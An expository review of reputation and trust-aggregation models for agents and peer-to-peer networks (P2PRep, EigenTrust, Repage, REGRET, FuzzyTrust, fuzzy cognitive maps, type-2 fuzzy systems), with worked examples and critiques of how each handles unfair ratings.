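A buyer with little or no experience of a merchant has to rely on witnesses, whose reports rarely agree. *A Fuzzy Logic Based Reputation Model Against Unfair Ratings* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2013) gives three reasons for the disagreement. Some witnesses lie to promote a merchant or to damage its competitors. The paper mentions a company that sold 100 user ratings for a piece of music on iTunes. Other reports are honest but out of date, like a restaurant review written before the chef left. Witnesses also have different tastes and standards, so what one calls "good" another may call "average".

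The buyer should ignore lies, give old reports less weight, and correct the reports of a strict witness. If a witness always rates deliveries 0.3 lower than the buyer would, its reports are as useful as the buyer's own once the buyer knows to add 0.3, so giving them less weight would waste good information.

Models also differ in how much dishonesty they allow for. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir distinguish three levels: witnesses are honest, they may hide or slant information without lying, or they may lie. They place eBay and SPORAS at the first level and AFRAS at the third.

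### Averages, minimums and trust in the witness

Suppose ten witnesses rate a merchant from 0 to 1. Six give it 0.9, two give it 0.5 and two give it 0.1. The mean is 0.66. The minimum, which Ramchurn and colleagues use within each group of witnesses, is 0.1.

If reports are combined by taking their mean, a single liar among ten witnesses can move the result by at most 0.1, but a liar with fifty false identities can outweigh everyone else. If the minimum is used, praise from accomplices can't raise the result above an honest witness's low rating, but one hostile witness can ruin any merchant's reputation.

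A third option is to weight each report by the buyer's trust in the witness. *Reputation-based decisions for logic-based cognitive agents* (Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues, 2012) explains that AFRAS does this using the witness's reputation, and that advice from a very reputable witness can count as much as the buyer's own experience. Suppose the buyer trusts the two harshest witnesses at 0.2 and the other eight at 0.8. The weighted mean is then 0.76, which suggests a good merchant. If the buyer instead trusts the six enthusiastic witnesses at 0.2 and the other four at 0.8, the same ten reports give 0.46, which suggests a mediocre one.

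These weights are only as reliable as the buyer's knowledge of its witnesses. AFRAS keeps one reputation for everything an agent does, so a merchant that sells excellent cartridges is also believed when it criticises a competitor, even though it has a motive to lie. A separate record of each agent's advice would be safer, but a new buyer has no such record for any agent.

### Giving low opinions more weight

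Ordered weighted averaging, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988, lets a buyer be cautious without knowing anything about its witnesses. The buyer sorts the reports from highest to lowest, $b_1 \ge b_2 \ge \dots \ge b_n$, and computes

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, b_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k = 1.
$$

Each weight applies to a position in the order, not to a particular witness. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum. Weights that increase towards the end of the list give a value between the two.

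Aringhieri, Damiani and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Techniques for Trust and Reputation Management in Anonymous Peer-to-Peer Systems*, use a version of this operator in P2PRep, a protocol for file-sharing networks, whose agents are called peers. A peer that wants a file broadcasts a request, picks one of the peers that offer it, and polls the network about that peer. It then removes suspicious votes, combines the rest, and downloads the file if the result is good enough.

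Each vote is the witness's own experience with the offering peer, rated from 0 to 1. Witnesses update this rating by almost the same rule as AFRAS, but the stored value is crisp, each download counts as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and a witness keeps a separate memory setting for every peer it has used.

To combine the votes, the polling peer groups equal ones together. If the different values are $v_1 > v_2 > \dots > v_d$, and $n_i$ witnesses gave the value $v_i$, the reputation is

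$$
R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} i\, n_i\, v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} i\, n_i}.
$$

Votes for the highest value have weight 1, votes for the next have weight 2, and so on. For the ten reports above, this gives

$$
R = \frac{1 \times 6 \times 0.9 + 2 \times 2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 2 \times 0.1}{6 + 4 + 6} = \frac{8}{16} = 0.50,
$$

compared with a plain mean of 0.66. If the polling peer has experience of its own, it adds this as one more vote with the highest weight of all, here 4. An experience of 0.9 would raise the result to 0.58.

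Aringhieri and colleagues give low votes extra weight because they assume that most peers are trustworthy, which makes a bad report rare and therefore informative. The rule guards against accepting a malicious peer whose accomplices praise it. This is sensible in file sharing, because a bad download may carry a virus, while wrongly rejecting a good peer usually means only another search.

The table shows the effect of adding an eleventh witness with an extreme vote. In the trust-weighted row, the buyer assigns a trust of 0.2 to this witness and the two harshest ones, and 0.8 to everyone else.

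| Rule | Original ten votes | With an extra vote of 0 | With an extra vote of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Weighted by trust | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| P2PRep | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.58 |

P2PRep reacts more strongly than the mean to a hostile vote and, surprisingly, also to the vote of 1. Yager's operator fixes its weights in advance, but P2PRep's weights depend on how many different values the witnesses send. A vote of 1 creates a new top group, so the weights of the other three groups change from 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 4. The low votes then count less relative to the votes of 0.9.

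For the same reason, a better opinion can lower a reputation, which an aggregation rule should never allow. If one of the two witnesses that voted 0.1 raises its vote to 0.11, the result falls from 0.50 to 0.48, because the remaining vote of 0.1 now forms its own group with weight 4.

Slanderers can exploit both the bias towards low votes and the grouping. Suppose a peer has ten honest votes of 0.9, and five attackers all vote 0. The mean falls to 0.60 and P2PRep's result to 0.45. If the attackers send 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 instead, they form five groups with weights from 2 to 6, and the result falls to 0.31. Rounding all votes to one decimal place would prevent this trick, but five votes of 0 would still lower P2PRep's result more than they lower the mean.

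P2PRep checks for some kinds of fraud. The polling peer looks for groups of votes with suspicious internet addresses, and contacts a random sample of voters to ask whether they really sent their votes. If it checks one vote in twenty and a check fails, it removes twenty votes of the same kind, assuming that about nineteen other forgeries escaped the sample. This works against forged votes, but not against a slanderer that votes under its own address and confirms its vote.

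### The test against EigenTrust

Aringhieri and colleagues compared P2PRep with EigenTrust, which spreads trust through a network by repeated averaging. Each peer $i$ subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from peer $j$ from its satisfactory ones and replaces a negative result with 0. It then divides by its total over all peers, so that the trust $c_{ij}$ it places in others adds up to 1. To judge a peer it has never met, it asks those it has met and weights each answer by its trust in whoever gave it:

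$$
t_{ik} = \sum_j c_{ij}\, c_{jk}.
$$

Suppose a peer places 0.75 of its trust in X and 0.25 in Y, while X places 0.2 of its trust in Z and Y places 0.8 in Z. The first peer's trust in Z is then $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.35$. Repeating this step adds the opinions of peers further along the chain of trust, until the values settle and every peer has one global score. To stop malicious peers from raising each other's scores, each round also gives a fixed share of the trust to a few peers that the designers trust from the start.

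EigenTrust's scores add up to 1 over the whole network, so in a network of 400 equally honest peers each would score 0.0025, however reliable its files were. The scores are therefore not probabilities of events such as being deceived, although the paper treats EigenTrust as representative of approaches that define reputation that way. A score can be read as the chance of arriving at a peer by following trust links at random, but the method has no prior and doesn't use Bayes' rule.

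The label "fuzzy" is doubtful too. *Fuzzy Trust Aggregation and Personalized Trust Inference in Virtual Social Networks* (Lesani and Montazeri, 2009) points out that P2PRep is fuzzy only in the sense that its trust values lie between 0 and 1. The experiment therefore compares two ways of averaging crisp numbers.

The simulated networks had 300 to 400 peers, 40% of which were malicious and served only malicious files. P2PRep limited each poll to between 5 and 15 voters, and EigenTrust started with 5% of peers trusted. A third method chose peers without checking reputation. The experiment was repeated 50 times on randomly generated networks, and the table gives the percentage of malicious downloads.

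| Queries in the network | No reputation check | EigenTrust | P2PRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37.4 | 16.8 | 30.6 |
| 4,000 | 37.8 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| 6,000 | 38.6 | 16.7 | 16.6 |
| 8,000 | 37.2 | 16.3 | 14.4 |
| 10,000 | 37.8 | 17.5 | 13.0 |

EigenTrust was much better at first, but P2PRep caught up after about 6,000 queries, or roughly 17 per peer. EigenTrust led early because it can draw on chains of acquaintances, while a P2PRep poll helps only if some voter has already used the peer. Aringhieri and colleagues say EigenTrust didn't improve later because each new experience has little effect on its matrix of trust values. Replacing negative values with 0 may also contribute, because it gives a known cheat the same local trust as a stranger.

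The simulation did not include false low votes against honest peers, the attack to which P2PRep is most vulnerable. Malicious peers always voted 1 for each other but gave honest opinions about everybody else, so giving low votes more weight could only help. For example, if four accomplices vote 1 for a malicious peer and two of its victims vote 0, the mean is 0.67 and P2PRep gives 0.50. The weights are also based on the assumption that bad behaviour is rare, but 40% of the simulated network was malicious.

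Degrees of trust probably had little effect on the result. If honest peers never served a bad file, every witness's experience of a peer was all good or all bad, so every vote was exactly 0 or 1. The paper also did not test P2PRep with a plain mean, a comparison that would have shown how much the ordered weights contributed.

### Keeping disagreement visible

All the rules so far return one number. A merchant that scores 0.5 may have ten lukewarm reports, or five excellent and five terrible ones. In the second case the buyer might want to find out whether half the witnesses are lying, or whether the merchant treats some customers badly.

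Lesani and Montazeri avoid this loss by combining whole fuzzy sets. Their users describe trust with five labels from "low" to "high", each a fuzzy set on the scale from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each witness's reported fuzzy set by a number that depends on the buyer's trust in that witness. It then takes the union of the results, meaning the highest membership at every point, and rescales it to peak at 1. Finally, it selects the words that best match the shape.

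In one example, two equally trusted witnesses rate the same person out of 10. One gives a 10 and the other gives a 0. The mean is 5, which neither witness believes. The fuzzy method instead returns "low or high". This result has two peaks with a gap between them, so AFRAS could not store it as a trapezoid.

A union records which opinions exist but not how many witnesses hold them. If ten witnesses are equally trusted, nine saying "high" and one saying "low" give the same result as one of each. Reports from witnesses whom the buyer hardly trusts also affect the result. If the five labels are evenly spaced triangles, a report from a witness with "low" trust still enters the union at a fifth of full height. Lesani and Montazeri acknowledge that the method ignores repetition and that "low or high" is often not much help to a user. They suggest giving more weight to opinions that most witnesses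 share.

They tested the method on a small network with ten trust links, assigning the five labels to the links in different combinations. For each combination, they simulated random walks from the person asking to the person in question. Each step was more likely to lead to a more trusted acquaintance, and the walk ended with somebody's direct opinion, which counted as favourable if it was at least half the maximum. The fuzzy method classified a person as reliable exactly when every walk ended in a favourable opinion. The mean classified some people as reliable even though almost every walk ended in an unfavourable one.

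The paper concludes that the fuzzy method is superior, but the criterion for comparing the methods largely guarantees this. A fuzzy result counts as "reliable" only if it has no membership below 0.5. A union keeps every opinion, so one unfavourable report prevents a "reliable" result. Both the method and the criterion therefore require unanimity, which the mean is not designed to detect. The fuzzy method also classified people as unreliable when up to 99.92% of the walks had ended in a favourable opinion.

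The Repage system (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006) keeps both the disagreement between witnesses and the number on each side. It describes a merchant with five weights that add up to 1, one for each label from "very bad" to "very good". For example, $(0.75, 0.25, 0, 0, 0)$ means mostly "very bad" and partly "bad". A sixth number records how strongly the agent holds the opinion. Sabater and colleagues argue that a single score is implausible in communication, because nobody is told that Jane is "0.234 good".

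They set several requirements for combining such evaluations:

- The order in which reports arrive must not matter.
- A report that expresses complete uncertainty, $(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, must leave the other reports unchanged.
- One more report should normally change the result gradually.
- The calculation must be easy.

Averaging the weights label by label breaks the second requirement. If one witness says "very good" and another has no idea, the mean is $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6)$, so the second witness has weakened the first one's report without any evidence against it. Repage instead multiplies the weights for each label and rescales the products to add up to 1:

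$$
w_i = \frac{\prod_j w_i^{(j)}}{\sum_k \prod_j w_k^{(j)}},
$$

where $w_i^{(j)}$ is the weight that report $j$ gives to label $i$. Multiplying every weight by 0.2 changes nothing after rescaling, so an uninformed witness has no effect.

The product fails if one witness says only "very good" and another only "very bad", because every product is then 0. Repage avoids this by first moving each report towards complete uncertainty, and it moves weaker opinions further. If both reports move halfway, they become $(0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. Their combination is about $(0.4, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07, 0.4)$, which shows two opposing opinions. Averaging the two reports on a single scale would give "neutral".

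This rule can hide disagreement. Suppose two witnesses are less absolute, one reporting $(0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.04, 0.01)$ and the other the same weights in reverse order. The products are largest in the middle, and the combination is about $(0.09, 0.21, 0.40, 0.21, 0.09)$. In Repage, the merchant is then most likely neutral, a label to which each witness gave a weight of only 0.15. The label-by-label mean, $(0.26, 0.17, 0.15, 0.17, 0.26)$, keeps the two peaks. It is better for detecting conflict, even though it handles uninformed witnesses badly.

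Multiplication also assumes that the witnesses are independent. Two halfway reports of "very good" combine to a weight of 0.9 on that label, which is reasonable if each witness placed its own order. But if ten agents repeat the same rumour, $(0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.28)$, their reports combine to a weight of about 0.95 on "very good", although the rumour itself gives that label only 0.28.

Bayes' rule would combine independent reports in exactly this way if the buyer initially considered all the labels equally likely. In 2012 Pinyol and colleagues interpreted the five weights as probabilities. In their example, a seller with weights $(0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, 0)$ delivers a product of quality below 20 with probability 0.8 and one of quality between 20 and 40 with probability 0.2. Sabater and colleagues had remarked that the fuzzy reputations in AFRAS looked more probabilistic than fuzzy. This applies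 at least as well to Repage, since Zadeh's degrees of membership need not add up to 1.

Repage also separates an agent's conduct as a seller from its conduct as an informant, which AFRAS does not. To judge a report, the buyer reduces its opinion of the informant to one number. It scores the five labels from 0 for "very bad" to 4 for "very good" and divides the weighted sum by 5. An informant rated $(0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0)$ gets $(0.2 + 0.4 + 1.8)/5 = 0.48$, so the buyer counts its report at a little under half strength but doesn't change the content. Even a perfect informant gets only 0.8, because the formula divides by the number of labels, 5, rather than the highest score, 4.

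Repage also distinguishes image, what an agent itself believes about a merchant, from reputation, what the agent believes others say about the merchant. An agent can pass on the rumour that a merchant cheats without believing it. In one demonstration, a buyer has completed two good purchases when four informants tell it that the seller has a bad reputation. Repage stores the good image and the bad reputation separately. REGRET would eventually mix the two, because it does not distinguish a witness's own opinion from gossip that the witness repeats.

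Keeping a conflict is useful only if the buyer acts on it, so Repage includes a component that suggests ways to resolve contradictions, such as asking more informants or placing a small order. In another demonstration, an informant of disputed honesty praises a seller, and the buyer tries a low-risk purchase that goes well. This improves the buyer's opinion of both the seller and the informant. The better opinion of the informant strengthens its earlier praise of the seller, so one good order counts more than once. Repage limits this effect by ignoring small changes, which soon stops the loop.

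These demonstrations illustrate the design but do not show that it leads to better choices. In the low-risk purchase demonstration, REGRET reached similar final values. Sabater and colleagues left experiments to future work. Paolucci (2007), in *On representation and aggregation of social evaluations*, later analyzed existing aggregation methods and proposed two ways to handle uncertainty in Repage.

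### Defending against unfair ratings

Liu and colleagues use fuzzy logic to weight the reports, which are themselves ordinary ratings from 1 to 5. Each weight depends on how recent the rating is, how similar the witness's past ratings are to the buyer's, and how many items the witness has rated. The model represents each of these three quantities as low, medium or high and applies 27 rules, such as "if all three are high, the weight is very high". Defuzzification turns the outcome into a number, and the merchant's or product's reputation is the weighted mean of its ratings.

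In the paper's worked example, a rating that is 34 periods old has a recency of only 0.17, but it still gets a weight of 0.75 because the witness has rated 64 items and its ratings closely match the buyer's. Rules let a designer state such a judgement directly, but they also make mistakes harder to see. In the printed list of rules, a rating of medium age from a similar witness with a medium record gets a high weight, while a recent rating from the same witness gets only a medium one. The paper doesn't explain why.

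The test started from real ratings of 300 products by 300 users of a commercial website. Its dishonest reports came from an unusually good source, a contest to lower the score of one product, which 134 users had rated. Each competitor controlled 20 false identities, and the contest produced 13,084 attacks. Liu and colleagues measured how many rating points each attack moved the product's score for users who had not rated it themselves. They compared their model with an earlier statistical method by Weng and colleagues, and with no defence.

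| | No defence | Weng method | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift across users | 0.4 to 0.5 in most attacks | 0.1 to 0.2 in all attacks | below 0.1 in 99.85% of attacks |
| Largest shift for any user | below 0.8 in all attacks | at least 1 in all attacks, nearly 3 in nine | below 0.4 in all attacks |

The Weng method reduced the average damage but left some users worse off than they would have been with no defence. Those users had rated few products, so the method had little basis for trusting honest witnesses. Attackers who had deliberately rated the same products looked more credible. The fuzzy model also remained effective when the experimenters combined ten attacks at random, with 200 false identities against the 134 honest raters.

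These results show that the model resists slander well, but they don't measure its accuracy. Each method was compared with its own score before the attack, so a method that ignored every new rating would have had a perfect result. The comparison also didn't include a crisp version of the model, such as one that multiplies the three quantities, so the contribution of the fuzzy rules is unknown.

The similarity measure is also weak. It is the cosine of the angle between two lists of ratings, which depends on their proportions and not their levels. In the worked example, the buyer rated seven products 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and the witness, whose ratings were nearly identical, scored 0.997. A witness that gave all seven the lowest rating, 1, would have scored 0.994. The model therefore cannot recognise a witness with much harsher standards, and much of its success may come from discounting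 false identities that had rated few or none of the products the buyer had rated.

The fuzzy model did worse on average than the Weng method in five attacks. The attackers first rated other products fairly, which made their identities look similar to honest users, and then rated the target unfairly. More fair ratings would have made the attack even stronger by making these witnesses appear more experienced. Liu and colleagues discuss two possible defences. A buyer could discard ratings that differ from the majority's, but this fails once the attackers are the majority. It could also discard ratings that contradict its own experience, but buyers often consult witnesses because they have no experience of their own.

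## Deriving trust from several factors with fuzzy rules and maps

Liu and colleagues used fuzzy rules to decide how much each rating should count. Similar rules can turn the details of an order into a judgement of the seller. In a weighted average, a strength in one aspect always offsets a weakness in another. A buyer may want this only in some cases, for example tolerating slow delivery when the goods are excellent but never overlooking a history of cheating because the price is low. If-then rules can state such preferences directly.

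### From an order to a score

Song, Hwang and colleagues (2005), in *Trusted P2P Transactions with Fuzzy Reputation Aggregation*, built FuzzyTrust, a reputation system for networks whose members trade directly with each other. In their example, an order has a quality of 0.84 and a delivery time of 0.26, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and two rules apply:

- If quality is very good and delivery time is moderate, the seller's score is high.
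- If quality is ordinary and delivery time is fast, the seller's score is medium.

Song and colleagues show their membership functions only as drawings, but the following degrees lead to the same result as theirs. Suppose the quality is very good to degree 0.6 and ordinary to degree 0.4, and the delivery time is moderate to degree 0.25 and fast to degree 0.75. Let "medium" be a triangle from 0.25 to 0.75 that peaks at 0.5, and "high" a triangle from 0.5 to 1 that peaks at 0.75. The program then takes four steps:

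1. It finds how strongly each rule applies, using the minimum for "and". The rule for "high" applies to degree $\min(0.6, 0.25) = 0.25$ and the rule for "medium" to degree $\min(0.4, 0.75) = 0.4$.
2. It cuts off the top of each triangle at that height, so "high" becomes a low plateau at 0.25 and "medium" a plateau at 0.4.
3. It superimposes the two shapes and keeps the higher one at every point.
4. It takes the centre of area of the combined shape, which is 0.60.

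Engineers call this procedure Mamdani inference, after Ebrahim Mamdani, who developed it in the 1970s to control machines.

With these degrees, the order fits "very good and fast" to degree $\min(0.6, 0.75) = 0.6$, which is better than it fits either rule. Suppose the designer adds a rule that gives such orders a "very high" score, where membership in "very high" rises from 0 at a score of 0.75 to 1 at a score of 1. The seller's score for the same order then rises from 0.60 to 0.67, only because the designer thought of that combination. Song and colleagues expect a real system to need tens or hundreds of rules.

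The centre of area also keeps scores away from the ends of the scale. A perfect order that triggers only the "very high" rule scores 0.92, because that rule's triangle extends down to 0.75.

### Choosing which raters to ask

FuzzyTrust combines the scores from a seller's customers in a weighted mean, and more fuzzy rules set the weights. Song and colleagues list five:

- A very large and recent transaction gets a very large weight.
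- A very small or very old transaction gets a small weight.
- A rater with a good reputation gets a very large weight for a large transaction.
- The same rater gets a medium weight for a small transaction.
- A rater with a bad reputation gets a very small weight.

Giving large transactions more weight makes it harder to build a good reputation on cheap goods and then cheat on expensive ones. However, the rules can conflict. A disreputable rater that has just made a very large purchase qualifies for both a very large and a very small weight. If both rules apply fully, the centre of area falls near the middle, and the rater gets a medium weight, which fits neither rule. A designer who wants a bad reputation to be decisive has to write that exception into the other rules.

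The table shows the four trading partners of one peer in the paper's example, all with transactions from the same week.

| Rater | Rater's reputation | Amount | Weight | Score it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer 28 | 0.8 | $399 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Peer 20 | 0.9 | $99 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Peer 9 | 0.7 | $10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Peer 4 | 0.5 | $15 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

FuzzyTrust asks only raters whose weight exceeds a threshold, here 0.7. The reputation is therefore

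$$
R = \frac{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 0.81.
$$

If all four raters answered, it would be 0.74. The threshold saves two queries but leaves out the smallest customers, so a seller that neglects small orders can look better than it is.

Song and colleagues introduced the threshold after studying eBay, where a few users make most of the trades. Some of them completed more than 10,000 transactions in three months, while small users completed a few dozen in several years. Asking every partner of a very busy trader would flood the network, so such traders get a higher threshold.

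The tests of FuzzyTrust used simulated networks of 100 to 10,000 peers, with trading patterns taken from eBay data. Malicious peers made up 30% of each network. They paid late or never when buying, and sent bad goods or nothing when selling. FuzzyTrust detected over 99% of them after four rounds of calculation. EigenTrust, the method of repeated averaging described earlier, converged about as fast but detected slightly fewer. In the largest network, FuzzyTrust needed 180,000 messages and EigenTrust needed 580,000.

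FuzzyTrust saves messages by asking only some of the raters, and a crisp formula based on amount, date and reputation could select them just as well. The detection rate is incomplete evidence because it counts only the malicious peers that the system caught. A system that flagged everybody would score 100%, and Song and colleagues do not report how many honest peers FuzzyTrust flagged. The peer in their example collects the scores about itself and works out its own reputation, so a dishonest peer could discard the bad scores. They leave secure storage of reputations to future work.

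### Judging witnesses by their relationships

In FuzzyTrust, the ratings of a reputable trader count for more, although a good seller may still lie about its rivals. REGRET uses fuzzy rules to judge a witness by its relationships instead. Sabater i Mir (2003), in *Trust and reputation for agent societies*, assumes that the buyer has a rough picture of which agents cooperate and which compete. The rules then set the credibility of a witness that reports on a merchant:

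| Relationship of the witness | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with the buyer | High | Very high | Very high |
| Competes with the buyer | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Cooperates with the merchant | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Competes with the merchant | Moderate | Low | Very low |

A witness with no relationship to either party has high credibility. Sabater i Mir chose pessimistic rules to be cautious when a witness's motives are unclear.

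These rules ignore what the witness reports. A merchant's close partner has a reason to praise the merchant, so the partner's praise deserves little credit, but its criticism would be unusually convincing. Praise from a competitor would also be unusually convincing. REGRET gives all of these reports very low credibility. A designer could fix this by adding a condition on whether the report is favourable, but this would require more rules.

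The rules matter less as the buyer gains experience. REGRET also compares a witness's earlier reports with what the buyer later found out for itself, and combines the two judgements:

$$
c = r\,a + (1-r)\,s.
$$

Here $s$ is the credibility given by the rules, $a$ is the accuracy of the witness's earlier reports, and $r$ is the reliability of that accuracy figure, which grows with the number of comparisons and their consistency. Suppose a witness cooperates closely with the merchant, so $s$ is 0.1, but its earlier reports were accurate, so $a$ is 0.9. Its combined credibility is 0.3 when $r$ is 0.25 and 0.74 when $r$ is 0.8. A badly chosen rule therefore does most harm to a newcomer, for whom $r$ is low because there are few comparisons.

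Relationships also help REGRET avoid counting the same rumour many times. It divides the possible witnesses into groups whose members deal with each other and asks only the best-connected members of each group, since the others probably have the same information.

Another set of rules infers a merchant's quality from its partners. If a merchant cooperates with one that sells good products, the buyer assumes that the first merchant's products are good too. Sabater i Mir calls this prejudice and argues that it gives agents a reason to choose honest partners. He wrote the credibility rules by hand from common sense and suggested that a learning method could replace them.

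### Distrust and insufficient trust

A low score can mean that the buyer expects to be cheated, or only that it has too little reason to cooperate. Griffiths and colleagues separate these attitudes on a scale from −1 to 1. They use "untrust" for insufficient trust and, following Marsh, "distrust" for the belief that another agent will act against one's interests. They add "undistrust" for negative trust that is too weak to justify a firm conclusion.

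Seven rules connect an agent's experience to these attitudes. For example, a "positive small" experience leads to untrust, a "positive big" one to high trust, and one near zero to "undistrust or untrust". Other rules combine the attitude with a seller's advertised price and quality. One rejects a distrusted seller that advertises high quality at a medium price. Here the labels let a designer make distrust a veto, whereas in a weighted sum an attractive enough offer could outweigh it.

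The way the model combines aspects of a deal is less convincing. It applies the seven rules separately to success, cost, quality and timeliness, and then superimposes the results. Like the union that Lesani and Montazeri use, this ignores how many times a result occurs. A seller with a perfect record on three aspects and the worst possible record on the fourth gets the same shape as a seller with a perfect record on one aspect and the worst possible record on the other three. Since the labels are symmetrical, both sellers get a trust of 0.

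Griffiths and colleagues tested the model with one simulated agent that chose among 50 others. It chose at random for the first 100 interactions, and after 200 they changed how reliable some of the others were. With a suitable memory length, the agent had clearly fewer failures than one that relied only on advertised price and quality. With a very short memory, it failed about as often as the agent without trust, and with a long memory it took much longer to adapt to the change. The comparison shows that remembering past behaviour helps, but not whether the fuzzy labels do, because the other agent had no trust model.

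### Trust as a map of beliefs

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone object to treating trust as a single estimate of success. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) contrasts Castelfranchi's approach, which emphasizes an agent's goals, beliefs and intentions, with the view of trust as "a mere probabilistic expectation". In Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, an agent that relies on another for a task believes that the other is able and willing to do it and that circumstances will allow it.

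Suppose a patient gives an operation a 60% chance of success. The surgeon may lack skill, may be skilled but careless, or may be excellent but work in a poorly equipped hospital. The patient should find a better surgeon in the first case, ask for closer supervision in the second, and change hospitals in the third, but cannot tell which to do from the 60% alone. This is a good reason to store the factors separately, but not to make them fuzzy, because a probabilistic model can also have separate variables for skill, care and equipment.

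Falcone (2003), in *Integrating Trustfulness and Decision Using Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, represents these beliefs in a fuzzy cognitive map, which he uses both to evaluate trust and to decide whether to delegate a task. Each node in the map stands for a belief or another factor, and each link has a weight for how strongly one node influences another. The program replaces each node's value with the weighted sum of the values of the nodes that feed into it, and repeats this until the values settle.

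Falcone, Piunti and colleagues, in *From Manifesta to Krypta*, use such a map to choose doctors that an agent has never met. With $E$ for past experience, $A$ for abilities, $D$ for dispositions such as caution, and $C$ for circumstances, the map adds up to

$$
S = 1.0\,(1.0\,E + 1.0\,A + 0.5\,D) + 0.5\,C.
$$

A final function converts $S$ to a value between −1 and 1 without changing the order of the candidates, so $S$ is enough to rank them.

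The agent cannot observe a doctor's abilities directly, but it can recognise the doctor's profession and temperament. Each profession or temperament is a category with a range of values for every relevant feature. For example, cautious doctors have a caution value between 90 and 100, and impulsive ones between 30 and 50. The match between a category and a task is the share of the category's range that lies above the value the task requires.

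In the paper's example, an appendix operation requires a caution of 90, an attention of 60 and an availability of 70. Cautious doctors fully meet the caution and attention requirements but don't meet the availability requirement at all, so their average match is 0.67. Impulsive doctors average 0.17. The operation also requires the maximum of 100 for manual skill and problem solving. The range for highly skilled surgeons only just reaches 100, so they score 0 on both requirements. Less skilled surgeons also score 0 on both, and each group averages 0.5 for ability.

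Suppose the agent must choose between a highly skilled but impulsive surgeon and a less skilled but cautious one, and has no experience of either. If we ignore a reduction that the model makes for requirements a category doesn't cover, the impulsive surgeon's sum is 0.58 and the cautious one's is 0.83 before circumstances are added. If the impulsive surgeon works in a well-equipped hospital ($C = 0.5$) and the cautious one in a poor one ($C = -0.5$), the sums become 0.83 and 0.58, and the agent chooses the impulsive surgeon. If circumstances had a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the sums would be 0.68 and 0.73, and the agent would choose the cautious one.

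The usual objection to these maps is that designers choose the weights, and in this case any weight above 0.25 reverses the choice. Falcone and colleagues set the weights themselves and took the ranges for each category from common sense instead of medical data. They mention work on learning the weights from results, which would largely answer the objection when an agent has enough results to learn from.

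This map has no loops, so its values settle once they have passed from the bottom to the top. Loops could represent, for example, how overwork reduces a doctor's ability, but Falcone and colleagues leave such effects out. The map also has no membership functions or if-then rules, and is fuzzy only in that beliefs have degrees.

The map's final value again does not show the factors that produced it. As Falcone and colleagues point out, a trust value of 0 can mean that the agent has no information or that good and bad evidence cancel out. To benefit from the theory, the agent has to examine the individual nodes before it acts.

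### How the number of rules grows

Adding a factor to a cognitive map requires one more weight, but adding one to a complete set of rules multiplies the number of rules. If each input has three labels, a complete set has $3^4 = 81$ rules for four inputs and 729 for six. Designers can omit some rules, but they can easily leave combinations that no rule covers.

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) illustrates fuzzy trust with three rules for judging a seller by its experience (the number of positive reviews) and reputation (the average rating). Trust is high if experience is high and reputation is good, medium if experience is medium and reputation is average, and low if experience is low or reputation is poor. These rules cover seven of the nine combinations, leaving out high experience with an average reputation and medium experience with a good reputation.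 If a seller clearly has one of these two combinations, no rule applies, so the program has no fuzzy output from which to calculate a score.

A designer can also arrange rules in stages. Acampora, Alghazzawi and colleagues (2015), in *An interval type-2 fuzzy logic based framework for reputation management*, first use 108 rules to judge a seller's latest transaction from the quality of the goods, the delivery time, communication and shipping. Another 225 rules combine the result with earlier trust, the age of that trust and the price. A single stage with the same inputs would need $108 \times 5 \times 3 \times 3 = 4{,}860$ rules. But the later rules receive only one value for the transaction, so they cannot treat poor goods differently from late delivery.

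The system has 450 rules, including 36 for judging buyers and 81 for weighting opinions. Reputation experts supplied the rules because Acampora and colleagues thought fixed training data would miss new kinds of fraud.

### Making the memberships themselves fuzzy

Experts may agree that a parcel is late but disagree about how late it is. An ordinary (type-1) membership function requires one exact degree, such as 0.5, while an interval type-2 fuzzy set allows a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6.

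The range carries through the calculation. If quality is good to a degree between 0.5 and 0.7, and delivery is prompt to a degree between 0.4 and 0.8, a rule that requires both applies to a degree between 0.4 and 0.7. The result is a range of scores, and Acampora and colleagues take its midpoint. The extra uncertainty can affect the score, but, as with a defuzzified trapezoid, the agent that uses the score doesn't receive the width of the range.

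Acampora and colleagues tested their system on about 5,000 real eBay transactions from 2013. They assumed that all the real traders were honest and added artificial malicious peers, numbering 5%, 10% or 20% of the real traders. Some of the malicious peers cheated everybody, some chose particular victims, some cheated at random, and some behaved well on cheap goods before cheating on expensive ones. In a further test, each system removed the bidders it classified as malicious from 1,000 simulated auctions, and the researchers counted how often a malicious bidder still won. The table gives averages over nine data sets.

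| System | Share of flagged peers that were malicious | Share of malicious peers flagged | Auctions won by a malicious peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-2 fuzzy | 0.87 | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| Type-1 fuzzy | 0.88 | 0.61 | 10.2% |
| eBay score | 0.89 | 0.71 | 7.9% |
| PeerTrust | 0.95 | 0.56 | 11.3% |
| EigenTrust | 0.09 | 0.84 | 21.0% |

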